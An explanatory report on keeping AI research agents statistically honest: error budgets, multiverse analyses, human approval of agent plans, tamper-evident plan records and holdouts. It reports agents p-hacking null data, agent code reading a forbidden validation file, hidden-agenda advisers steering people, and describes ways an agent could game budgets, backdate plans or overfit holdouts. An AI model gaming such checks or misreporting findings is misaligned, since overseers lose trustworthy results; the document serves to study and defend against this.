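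The rule is very strict for an agent that finds nothing. After 1,999 tests without a discovery, the threshold for test 2,000 is about 0.00000009, far below Bonferroni's. The agent should therefore test its most promising ideas first. Later versions of the rule are less strict. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes LORD++, whose thresholds are never lower than those of the version above, and SAFFRON, which also estimates how many of the tested nulls are true. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON in an automated system for auditing language models.

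### Making the accounting compulsory

An agent can easily ignore a correction that exists only as an instruction or optional software. Sargsyan's system prevents this with a controlling program, written in Haskell, that has a single function for testing a hypothesis. That function runs the experiment, computes the LORD threshold from the saved record of earlier tests, makes the decision and updates the record. The program gives the agent no way to compare a p-value with 0.05 instead.

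The same program writes a fixed frame for each experiment before the language model writes any code. The model fills in the method to try and receives only exploratory data. The frame then loads the validation data and runs the statistical test itself.

Sargsyan checked the mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean proof establishes the limit on the sum of the thresholds and the resulting limit on the expected number of false findings. It also proves full control of the false discovery rate, but only for thresholds that don't depend on earlier discoveries. For LORD as the system runs it, full control still depends on Javanmard and Montanari's conventional proof.

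The Lean theorem requires an implementation to meet four conditions:

1. The p-values must be valid. If an effect does not exist, the chance of a p-value at or below 0.01 must be no more than 1%, and likewise for every other level.
2. Each threshold must depend only on earlier results. The program computes it from the saved record.
3. The p-value of a true null must be independent of earlier decisions. Each hypothesis gets its own validation data, set aside before testing begins. Reusing one holdout would need other safeguards.
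4. The thresholds must not overspend the budget. A separate computer-checked proof covers rounding errors for up to 10,000 tests.

The third condition can require a lot of data. If each of 2,000 tests needed 906 fresh items per arm, the agent would need more than 3.6 million items, and LORD's stricter thresholds would raise that number further.

Keeping the validation data away from the agent also takes more than an instruction. Sargsyan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the exact location of the validation file and told it that only its validation accuracy counted. All the working code it wrote read the file when it was there. None of the code succeeded when Sargsyan ran it in a sandbox without the file, but the released system does not yet run this sandbox automatically.

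### Where the accounting can fail

Correct error accounting doesn't make up for invalid p-values. Sargsyan had the system test five ways of improving a classifier on a small dataset about wine. A common but invalid test, which treated 30 overlapping splits of the data as independent, gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave p-values of 0.125 or more for the same three ideas. On simulated data with no effect, the invalid test gave significant results 37% of the time at the 5% level. The system also can't detect when the agent has made a baseline artificially weak.

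An agent that picks its analysis after looking at the data produces invalid p-values, even if it then corrects for multiple tests. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. An agent that looks at 30 outcomes, drops 24 and corrects for the remaining six has corrected for too few tests.

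Gunsilius and colleagues offer a way to correct a p-value when the analysis wasn't planned in advance. They rerun the agent many times on random parts of the data, measure how much more often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks good, and multiply the original p-value by that ratio. In one set of simulations, this cut the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 reruns per dataset. Planning the test in advance is still better when possible, because it needs no reruns and is more likely to detect a real effect. In one comparison, a planned test detected a real effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test detected it only 49% of the time.

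The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related, and LORD's requires independence. An alternative for dependent tests uses e-values. An e-value measures evidence as the amount a gambler would have after staking $1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that make the expected return no more than $1 if the null is true. The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg works under any form of dependence, but a lone finding among 2,000 tests needs an e-value of at least 2,000/0.05 = 40,000.

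Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tried this at Google DeepMind on systems in which language models look for patterns in other models' behavior. Without a correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The e-value procedure reduced that rate to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost discoveries, partly because it doesn't require the number of hypotheses to be fixed in advance.

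Someone also has to decide which tests share a budget. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats tests as one family if a researcher could have picked a winner from among them. Under this sensible rule, a single confirmatory test, fixed in advance, needs no correction for the 40 variants the agent tried during development. But if a company runs 200 such projects and announces only the successes, the 200 final tests form a family, even though each looks like a single planned test within its own project.

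Splitting tests among agents can therefore defeat the correction for multiple testing. If 20 agents each run 100 independent tests of true nulls and each applies its own Bonferroni correction, the chance of at least one false finding is about 63%, compared with 5% under a shared budget. With LORD, an agent that has run 1,999 tests without a discovery could open a new project and raise its significance threshold nearly 3,000-fold, back to 0.00027.

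The error budget has to be managed centrally for all the agents. Javanmard and Montanari describe an earlier scheme for shared scientific databases, in which the database's managers control the error rate and researchers contribute new samples for each test they run. A company could have one server issue thresholds to all its agents, with a person deciding what counts as a new project. Agents working in parallel could each receive a fixed part of the budget, such as 0.0025 for each of 20 agents.

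That person should also exclude tests with known answers. Otherwise, an agent could "discover" 20 well-established facts, gain up to 0.045 of error budget for each, and use it all to test wild guesses. The false discovery rate would stay within its limit because the 20 known facts are true, but the new findings might all be false.

### Running every reasonable analysis

An error budget suits an agent that tests many different claims. For a single claim that could reasonably be analysed in many ways, a multiverse analysis, which runs and reports all of those analyses, may be more useful. Agents have made this cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal for $28 to $96 each, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time.

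In their system, one agent lists the possible choices and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid. Before any estimates exist, the second agent also chooses how to judge significance. A third runs the resulting grid of specifications, and a fourth checks the code. The ten grids contained 1,755 specifications in total.

The system reproduced every paper's original estimate, but many conclusions depended on particular analytical choices. In six papers, at least 90% of the specifications for the main result gave an estimate in the published direction. Statistical significance was much less stable, and in two papers no specification gave a significant estimate in the published direction. Five papers made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data did not support. In one of them, the authors wrote that clustering the standard errors at the level of treatment assignment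 made no difference, but every headline result lost its significance when the agents clustered them that way.

These percentages depend on which model draws up the list. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with another company's model, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. The share of supporting specifications is not the probability that the claim is true. For one paper, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published result, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment.

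A multiverse analysis can also involve choices that affect its result. In another paper, all 216 specifications gave a positive effect, and the agents tested the whole set by recomputing it at false treatment dates. The test first gave a p-value of 0.09. The code review then found that the real date contaminated many of the comparisons, and the corrected test gave 0.035. The correction seems justified, but a reader would trust the result more if the team had specified the test in advance.

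Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, judge a single reported result by its "m-value", which measures how extreme the result is among the multiverse of analyses that pass a methodological review. Agents produced 4,392 such analyses of whether immigration reduces support for welfare, for about $100, and 71% of the analyses gave a negative estimate. But an ordinary m-value doesn't rule out selection. Gunsilius and colleagues found an ordinary m-value of 0.23 for one agent's result on the same question, yet the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favorable.

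A multiverse analysis works better than one planned test when people have already seen the data and experts disagree about how to analyze them. It is also a good way to check someone else's published claim. A planned test is better when the agent can collect new data and someone needs a yes-or-no answer with a known error rate. A multiverse analysis can't rule out a chance pattern that appears in all its specifications.

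## Getting a person's approval before the run

An error budget limits how many false findings an agent can report, but someone still has to decide whether each planned test is a fair way to answer a useful question. The obvious solution is to have a person read and approve the plan before the run. The value of this approval depends on whether the approver can change the plan in practice and on what they promise in return.

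### Approval in laboratories and journals

Under GLP, the sponsor approves the protocol and the study director signs it, but neither is independent. The sponsor usually hopes the product will pass, and the study director usually works for a laboratory that the sponsor is paying. The sponsor also doesn't commit to any particular action if the results are bad.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the researchers' plan before they run the study. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. The editor can then reject the plan, ask for changes or grant "in-principle acceptance", which commits the journal to publish the paper as long as the researchers follow the plan and meet basic standards of quality. When reviewers see the paper again after the study, they can't reject it for a null result, except in rare cases where a fault in the method has made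 the study uninformative.

A journal's approval before the run has more force than a sponsor's signature because both sides give something up. To get published, the researchers accept changes they might otherwise resist. The journal can no longer reject the paper for a dull result, so the researchers gain much less from searching for an exciting one.

A company could make a similar agreement internally. Before running the test of 906 items per arm described earlier, the team could agree to adopt the new training method if it passes, drop it if it fails, and file the report either way. The person who launched the agent would then have less reason to ask for a second analysis.

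AI researchers have rarely used registered reports. Some years ago the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the 20 leading AI journals and found that none offered the format. He couldn't find any registered reports on AI elsewhere either. One reason is that researchers in a fast-moving field race to publish, and an extra round of review slows them down. Another is that much AI research appears at annual conferences with one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no place for a plan to be judged first. A conference that did accept a plan would be left with a description of an experiment and no results if the researchers missed the final deadline. An earlier survey by Gundersen had found that 81% of the research at top AI conferences was experimental, so he rejected the excuse that AI research is mostly theoretical. He thought AI journals should offer the format.

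*Nature* now accepts registered reports in all its subjects, which gives AI researchers at least one prominent outlet. Some journals shorten the wait for review by letting researchers announce a submission date, so that editors can find reviewers in advance. But an agent may finish its experiment in an afternoon, and even a fast journal would take far longer to review the plan. For most automated experiments, the approver will therefore be a colleague, who has less time than a journal's reviewers and more reason to want the project to go ahead.

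### When approval is only nominal

Approval can be a formality when the approver lacks the time to read the plan, enough independent knowledge to judge it, a real option to refuse it, or information about the alternatives.

A lack of knowledge is easy to overlook because an agent's work tends to look finished. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete the same data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more. Still, an approver who knows the experiment only through the agent's plan is in much the same position as the heavy delegators.

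An approver's formal right to refuse can be ineffective. A manager who asked for the experiment is unlikely to block it. An agent can also answer every refusal with a revised plan a minute later. Suppose an approver has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad plan each time the agent submits it, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that the plan passes at least once in five submissions is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The record should therefore show every submission, and a revised plan should go back to the same person with the changes marked.

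The alternatives are usually missing because a plan describes only what the agent has decided to do. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report by the non-profit AI institute Ai2 on interviews with 17 scientists in 2026, notes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent omitted as well as whether its answer is right. They may also need to know which designs it omitted. A plan may name a good statistical method without mentioning an equally good one that might lead to the opposite recommendation.

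### The Anthropic trial of October 2026

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. The full paper, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what.

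Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and had set a threshold of a 3% to 4% productivity gain. The participants analysed the cooperative's data with Claude Code, then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

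The task contained five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Comparison method | Adjust for differences in the farms' levels | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
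| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip that participants didn't know about determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, never to falsify data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

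On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored its rival. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flips determined about 72% of the decisions and participants made the other 28% themselves. Half of that 28% would match the agent's option by chance, and adding this 14% to the 72% gives 86%.

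Among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, so very few people switched when the agent agreed with them.

The agent's assigned view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure. The result makes sense because the choice of measure and method affects the estimate, and the board's threshold turns the estimate into a recommendation.

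The participants' accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's views had been assigned, and participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

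Much of the agent's influence seems to have come from speaking first. It stated its preference before the participant took a position in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This resembles anchoring, which also affects experienced people without their noticing. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, estate agents relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as undergraduates did, but largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

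Neither research experience nor education reliably protected participants in the Anthropic trial, and trust in AI made no reliable difference either, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report. Iqbal's experts did resist the agent more often. The two findings are compatible because knowledge helps people spot an invalid analysis, and both options in the Anthropic trial were valid. All 50 participants in that trial also had some training in the method, so it could not compare experts with beginners.

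Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and in 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Removing the agent would restore the analyst's independence but lead to many more mistakes.

The trial has several limits. It used one task with invented data, and the participants were new to farming. Just under a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started, which makes it a weaker commitment than one made at the outset, though a 72-point effect is much too large for late registration to explain. The most important limit is that they told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent has no such instruction, but it still tends to make the same choices. Without an assigned view, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

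### Approving the agent's preferences

A person who approves an agent's draft may therefore be approving the agent's preferences. A time stamp doesn't fix this, because it shows only that the plan predates the results, and the preferences are already in the plan by then. The trial's four analytical decisions allow 16 specifications, and an agent could propose any of them without making an error a reviewer could identify.

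Some of this is harmless, since somebody has to choose and the agent's choice may be as good as anyone's. The harm is greater if the agent's preference follows the user's wish, as it did in the experiments on wording, because the approver is then approving a choice made to please someone. It is also greater if many teams use the same model, because fifty teams could each approve a plan separately and appear to confirm one another when they had all accepted the same defaults.

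An agent with a hidden aim would be more dangerous still, and the approver might not notice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial and emotional decisions. Two of the three advisers secretly promoted a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these two shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points, but 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful. The participants were choosing things like fitness trackers, so the numbers may not carry over to scientists reviewing a plan. Even so, an approver's satisfaction with an agent is poor evidence that its advice was good.

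Participants in the Anthropic trial made their choices in conversation with the agent over about an hour, and were not asked to approve a finished written plan before the run. Formal approval might work better, because the approver sees all the choices in one place and has not helped to make them, or worse, because the agent has discarded the alternatives before the approver sees the plan. The 86% figure is good evidence that experts defer to agents, but it doesn't predict how often an approver would approve a plan unchanged.

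### Ways to give approval substance

Several changes to the procedure could give the approver more influence, though the evidence for them comes from settings other than the approval of an agent's plan.

The most promising change is for the approver to fix the main outcome and the decision rule before seeing the draft. In the farming task, this might mean writing "crop yield per hectare, enrolled farms, roll out if the estimated gain is at least 3%". The trial offers some support, since participants who had already taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas only 14% of all choices went against the agent. But people who take a side early may be harder to persuade anyway, and they still switched 60% of the time, so a private opinion is not enough. The approver should file the choice, and anyone who changes it later should have to record the reason and whether the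 agent suggested the change.

Settling the plan before the run is practical. InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026) describes an agent that starts from the user's analysis plan, then estimates the effect and writes the report. The approver needn't write the whole plan, and probably shouldn't, because the analyses done without AI contained many serious flaws.

The agent could also present rival designs. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first, but their trial tested neither idea. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An agent asked for a rival can offer a weak one that makes the design it prefers look good. It would be safer to have separate agents argue for each design, show the designs in random order and leave out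 any recommendation. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. Before the run, an approver can't know how the conclusions would change, but the agents can apply both designs to the same artificial data and show where the verdicts differ.

Asking the approver for a prediction would show whether they understand the plan. In the 906-item example, the approver might have to say what the report will conclude if the baseline fails 181 items and the variant fails 160. The correct answer is that the test did not show an improvement, since the variant needed 148 failures or fewer. The approver could also give a probability that the variant will pass. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.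 Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so an approver who does no better than that over several dozen plans has shown little knowledge of which ideas work. This method is untested for approvals, and a person can forecast well and still miss a flaw in the design.

An organisation could measure more directly how well an approver catches flaws by planting some. It would add a plan with a known fault to the queue, such as one that lets the agent retry failed items only for the new method, and withdraw it before the run if the approver passes it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a similar technique in a randomised experiment, giving education experts deliberately inaccurate marks for student work and recording how they revised them. A few planted flaws can reveal a serious problem. If an approver misses all ten, their true chance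 of catching such a flaw is probably below 26%, because at that rate they would miss ten in a row only 5% of the time.

An organisation can't use planted flaws to detect deference on choices where both options are sound. It could instead use the trial's method and flip a coin to choose which option the agent recommends in each of a sample of plans. An approver who chose independently would agree with the agent on about 20 of 40 such decisions. About 95% of the time, the number would be between 14 and 26. Someone who deferred as much as the trial's participants would agree on about 34. The approvers should know that this happens from time to time, but not in which plans. They would have to pick an option themselves, because if they could only say yes or no, they might reasonably accept either one.

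All these measures take time, so none will work if there are too many plans. If an agent submits 200 plans a day and each takes 30 minutes to read, the reading takes 100 hours, a full eight-hour day for more than 12 people. One person would have 2.4 minutes per plan, barely enough to read the title and the sample size. If the team allows only five confirmatory runs a day, the reading takes 2.5 hours.

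Rationing approvals doesn't have to slow the agent's search, because exploratory runs can continue without approval. It also allows a less strict significance threshold for each test. With a Bonferroni correction and a combined error rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.01 for five tests and 0.00025 for 200. Rationing also makes refusal normal, since an approver with twelve candidates for five places has to turn down seven. But if the agent picks the five, its preferences settle the choice before the approver sees anything. A person should therefore choose from a list of everything the agent considered worth testing. Nobody in the Anthropic trial faced such a queue, so this too remains untested.

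### A model as approver

Another way to handle 200 plans is to have a second model approve them. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related skill in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose between two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

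With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The best score in August was therefore only about two standard errors above chance, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model systematically picks worse proposals. But the rerun gives no sign that newer models are getting better at picking the stronger proposal. The human figure is not very high either, so a single expert's approval can also be wrong.

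Much of what an approver does is easier than choosing the better of two proposals. A model can check whether a plan is complete, whether two thresholds contradict each other and whether the code matches the text, and it can send defective plans back before a person spends time on them. However, *TASTE* gives little reason to trust a model to judge whether the experiment is worth running.

A reviewing model may also share the drafting agent's habits. If an agent chooses the same five options in 91% of its runs, a copy of that agent will probably treat those options as normal when it reviews them. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor also passed searches that had reached the desired answer through defensible choices. A model from another company would have somewhat different habits, as Gao and Xiao found when a second company's model changed the verdict on four of ten papers.

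Someone also has to answer for the decision to approve a plan. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that the scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose the agents' part in it and respond to questions about it. The same argument applies to approval, so a model can recommend that a plan go ahead, but a person should sign it. The record should state which choices that person made before reading the draft.

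## Proving that the plan came before the results

An approver's signature shows who accepted a plan, but the date beside it is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. A reader who wasn't there needs evidence that nobody has changed the plan since a certain date, and that nobody who wrote it knew the deciding results on that date. Cheap software can prove the first almost completely. The second is much harder to prove, because an agent can run an experiment in ten minutes, delete the output, and then write a plan with a genuine time stamp.

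### Showing that a plan has not changed

The basic tool is the hash of the plan's file. Most of the projects in this section use SHA-256, a method that turns a file of any length into 64 characters. To check a plan, a reader applies the same method to the published file and compares the output with the hash the researchers recorded earlier. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for this check. Its plans are in a git repository, a store of files that keeps every saved version (a "commit"). The reader retrieves the version with a given label and recomputes the plan's hash.

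Even a harmless change to a file makes its hash check fail. *ContextEcho* (2026) comes with 15 planning documents and a list of their hashes. In the copies for anonymous peer review, six of the documents have a placeholder instead of the author's name, so they fail the check. All 15 originals pass. A failed check shows that a file has changed, but a person still has to find out whether the change matters.

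A hash also doesn't show when a plan was written. Someone who rewrites a plan after seeing the results can compute a new hash and replace the old one. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) concedes that its own hashes don't prove that the plan came before the data, because the researchers could still edit the files and no third party had dated them.

An outside time stamp fixes this. The usual standard, RFC 3161, works as follows:

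1. The researcher computes the plan's hash and sends only the hash to a time-stamping service.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the two together with its private cryptographic key.
3. The researcher keeps the signed record with the plan.
4. A reader recomputes the plan's hash and uses the service's public key to check that the signature covers that hash and that time.

The service never sees the plan, so the plan can stay secret, and the researcher can't backdate it without the service's help.

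A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) stores the whole plan and dates it, and researchers can usually keep the plan private for a while. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used two OSF registrations, dated 1 and 5 October 2026, which stayed private until the paper appeared. The first fixed the data, wording and budget before a pilot. The second fixed the final settings after the pilot, before anyone had seen a confirmatory response. When each round started, the program copied the registration's web address into that round's record. The address didn't exist until the researchers had registered the plan, so the record can't be older than the plan. Someone could still put older results into a new record, but only deliberately.

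| Method | What a reader can check | What a dishonest researcher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in the researcher's own files | The plan matches the hash | Rewrite both |
| Commit in a private repository | Nothing, until the researcher releases it | Alter the dates or the history before release |
| Hash with an outside time stamp | The plan existed by that time | Lock many plans and reveal one |
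| Public registry | The plan existed by that time, and which other plans the researcher made public there | Run the experiment first and register afterwards |

### Plans locked in private

Many AI researchers use only the first two methods, and several 2026 papers disclose this. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) measured how similarly image models and language models represent the same scene. Kutlu's program runs the main experiment only if the plan's hash matches the recorded one. This protects well against accidental changes. It would also stop an agent from editing the plan halfway through, if the agent can't edit the check. But Kutlu locked the plans locally instead of putting them in a public registry, and therefore avoids the word "preregistration".

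*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) also kept its plan in a private repository. The public release includes the plan and a file listing the dates when the researchers first saved the plan, each amendment and the results. But git takes its dates from the user's own computer, and the user can rewrite the history, so this list is still the researchers' own account.

*Computation, not weight access* (2026) lists when the researchers saved each plan in their private repository and when the first run began. In four of the nine experiments, both happened in the same minute. A script that saves the plan and then launches the run would produce this pattern, so it isn't a sign of misconduct. But in those cases nobody else had time to read the final plan before the run.

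Researchers can have a good reason to keep part of a study's record private. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), registered on OSF on 27 May 2026, tested models on 900 questions. The researchers released only 100 of them, because later models might otherwise train on the full set and make the test useless. The original repository contains all 900, so the public one starts with a fresh history. Reviewers can ask for the original and check its files against the published hashes.

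Xu and Chen (2026) held themselves to an unusually strict standard in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, which reports four studies of whether an automated search for better prompts and settings improves a language model. They registered the fourth study on OSF but failed to save some of the required hashes before the first call of the replication stage. They therefore label all of that study's results as descriptive, although nothing suggests that anyone changed the plan.

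### What a lock misses

A genuine time stamp is weak evidence if the researcher time-stamped many plans and showed only one. Suppose an experiment has ten yes-or-no outcomes. There are 1,024 possible sets of predictions, and an agent can write and time-stamp a plan for each in a few minutes. Exactly one plan will predict every outcome correctly. If the researcher publishes that plan and deletes the other 1,023, readers will see an impressive forecast with a valid date.

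Each new plan can include the previous plan's hash, so that a missing plan leaves a visible gap. But a researcher could still keep several such chains and reveal only one. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the list of plans, for example in a registry or on a company server that the agent's operator can't edit.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned formats for written theories using the Randomness Beacon, a series of random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The plan named a future number in the series. An outside time stamp shows that the plan existed 1 hour and 54 minutes before that number did, so nobody could have chosen the analysis to suit the random assignment. The program will not start unless the time stamp is earlier than the number.

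The same researchers had sealed three earlier versions of the study and abandoned each before reading any results. They disclose all three, with a dated record for each, but the reader has to trust that there were no others. They also admit that what they learned from these versions about timing, the instrument and the fragile parts of the design could have shaped the final plan.

Time stamps can't reveal a secret trial run, because it leaves no plan behind. Such a run does the most harm when the final test reanalyses the same data. The same limit applies to records of results. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) notes that outside time stamps would expose later tampering with its published database but can't rule out changes made before the researchers sealed it.

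### Public registries for AI-generated hypotheses

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central registry where AI systems would have to record each hypothesis in a machine-readable form before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. An agent could do this with one automatic call to the registry's server. Bisht and colleagues argue that compliance would be so easy that anyone who avoided it would be doing so deliberately. The registry would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish and which could help train later systems.

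They acknowledge that getting everyone to agree and comply would be hard. An operator who wants to hide failed attempts could disconnect the agent from the registry, so some other party, such as a journal, would have to refuse results that have no registry entry. The proposal also covers exploratory runs, for which a one-line entry saying that the run took place would be enough to keep the count of attempts accurate.

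Duplicate registrations would be another difficulty. AsPredicted, a registry popular with psychologists, flags and blocks near-identical submissions, which makes it harder to register many versions of one study. Even honest agents would trigger such a filter. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to propose new hypotheses based on published papers and found that the models' ideas were very similar. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. A registry for agents should therefore link similar entries and show readers how many there are, since blocking them would shut out honest work.

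### Locking the plan before the agent reads the data

Software that controls both the plan and the data can withhold the results until the plan is final, which a time stamp cannot do. Wei, Zhu and colleagues built such a system for brain imaging, described in *CONFIRM* (November 2026). A language model turns a question, such as whether the hippocampus is smaller in people with dementia, into a structured file. The file states the outcome, the groups, the expected direction, the variables to adjust for, the datasets, the number of tests and the criteria for passing. A program checks that the file is complete, then hashes and locks it before reading any outcome data. Fixed code runs the analysis, and the language model only writes up the results. Another check removes any number in the write-up that doesn't match the output.

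Five automatic checks then decide whether the agent may report the finding:

- The result must stay significant after correction for every test tried.
- The analysis must not omit any measured difference in site, scanner or software that is associated with the variable under study.
- The sample must be large enough to detect a modest effect.
- At least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses must agree.
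- The effect must appear again in separate data.

For the first check, the program counts the tests declared in the plan, those in the agent's history and those that the code ran, and uses the largest of the three counts. An agent therefore gains nothing by declaring one test and running 50. If the history is missing, the claim fails.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 deliberately flawed claims. The strictest version accepted none of them and the loosest accepted 3%, while four other methods, including judgement by language models, accepted 23% to 38%. The strictest version accepted 48% of 31 claims that the published literature supports, compared with 48% to 65% for the other methods.

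These results support the fixed checks, but they don't show how many false findings freezing the plans prevents, because every method in the comparison received the same claims with the plans already frozen. Most of the benefit came from the check for site and scanner differences. Without it, the strictest version would have accepted 24 percentage points more of the flawed claims, whereas removing the correction for multiple tests made no difference.

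The system also wrote and ran 289 plans of its own and confirmed 74 of the claims. Wei and colleagues could retest 65 of the confirmed claims on data that the system had not used before, and 16 of them (25%) passed all five checks again, compared with five of 144 rejected claims (3%). The 25% looks worse than it is because another 22 confirmed claims failed only the check on sample size.

The lock shows that the program had not read the outcome data in that run before the plan was final. It doesn't rule out that an earlier run had opened the same files, or that the language model's training data included information about the answer. The second possibility matters here because many papers have already used the same imaging datasets.

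Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TruthInsightBench* that when an agent works in one continuous session, the session can't provide evidence that the criteria for testing a claim came first. The agent has all the data from the start, so a file called "plan" that appears halfway through might describe what the agent has already seen. The study gave four coding agents 40 sets of scientific data and asked them to find and support their own claims. Part of the score covered whether a claim held up on independent data under criteria set in advance. All four agents scored below 1% of the available points on that part, mainly because they rarely set data aside to test a claim, even when they could have.

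One proposal is to split the task into two phases. The agent would first submit its claim and the criteria for judging it, and only then receive the validation data. Separate sessions let an outsider see this order because someone other than the agent controls when the data is released.

### Holdouts and how they wear out

A holdout is data that someone keeps from the agent until its search is over. It can show that the agent didn't know the results, but only if the agent can't reach it. A sandbox like Sargsyan's is one way to ensure this. The holdout also has to stay unused, because every score the agent receives from it reveals a little about the answers.

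A worked example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the agent has no ability to answer them. It submits 101 sets of random guesses and receives a score for each. The standard deviation of these scores is 1.58 percentage points, so they mostly fall between 47% and 53%. The agent reverses every set that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. On average, the sets now score about 51.3%. The agent then combines them by majority vote on each question. If each of 101 votes is right with probability 0.513, the majority is right with probability

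Φ(√(2/π) × √(101/1000)) ≈ Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The combined answers score about 60%, more than six standard errors above chance, but on new questions they would score 50%. Simply keeping the best of the 101 sets would have given about 54%. The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. A program that keeps whatever raises the score and builds on it will move in the same direction.

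Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed this problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015) and proposed a way to make a holdout last longer. A program compares the agent's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns only the training score, which the agent could have computed anyway. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the answer against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the agent needs a new holdout. For a single confirmatory test, scoring the holdout once is simpler.

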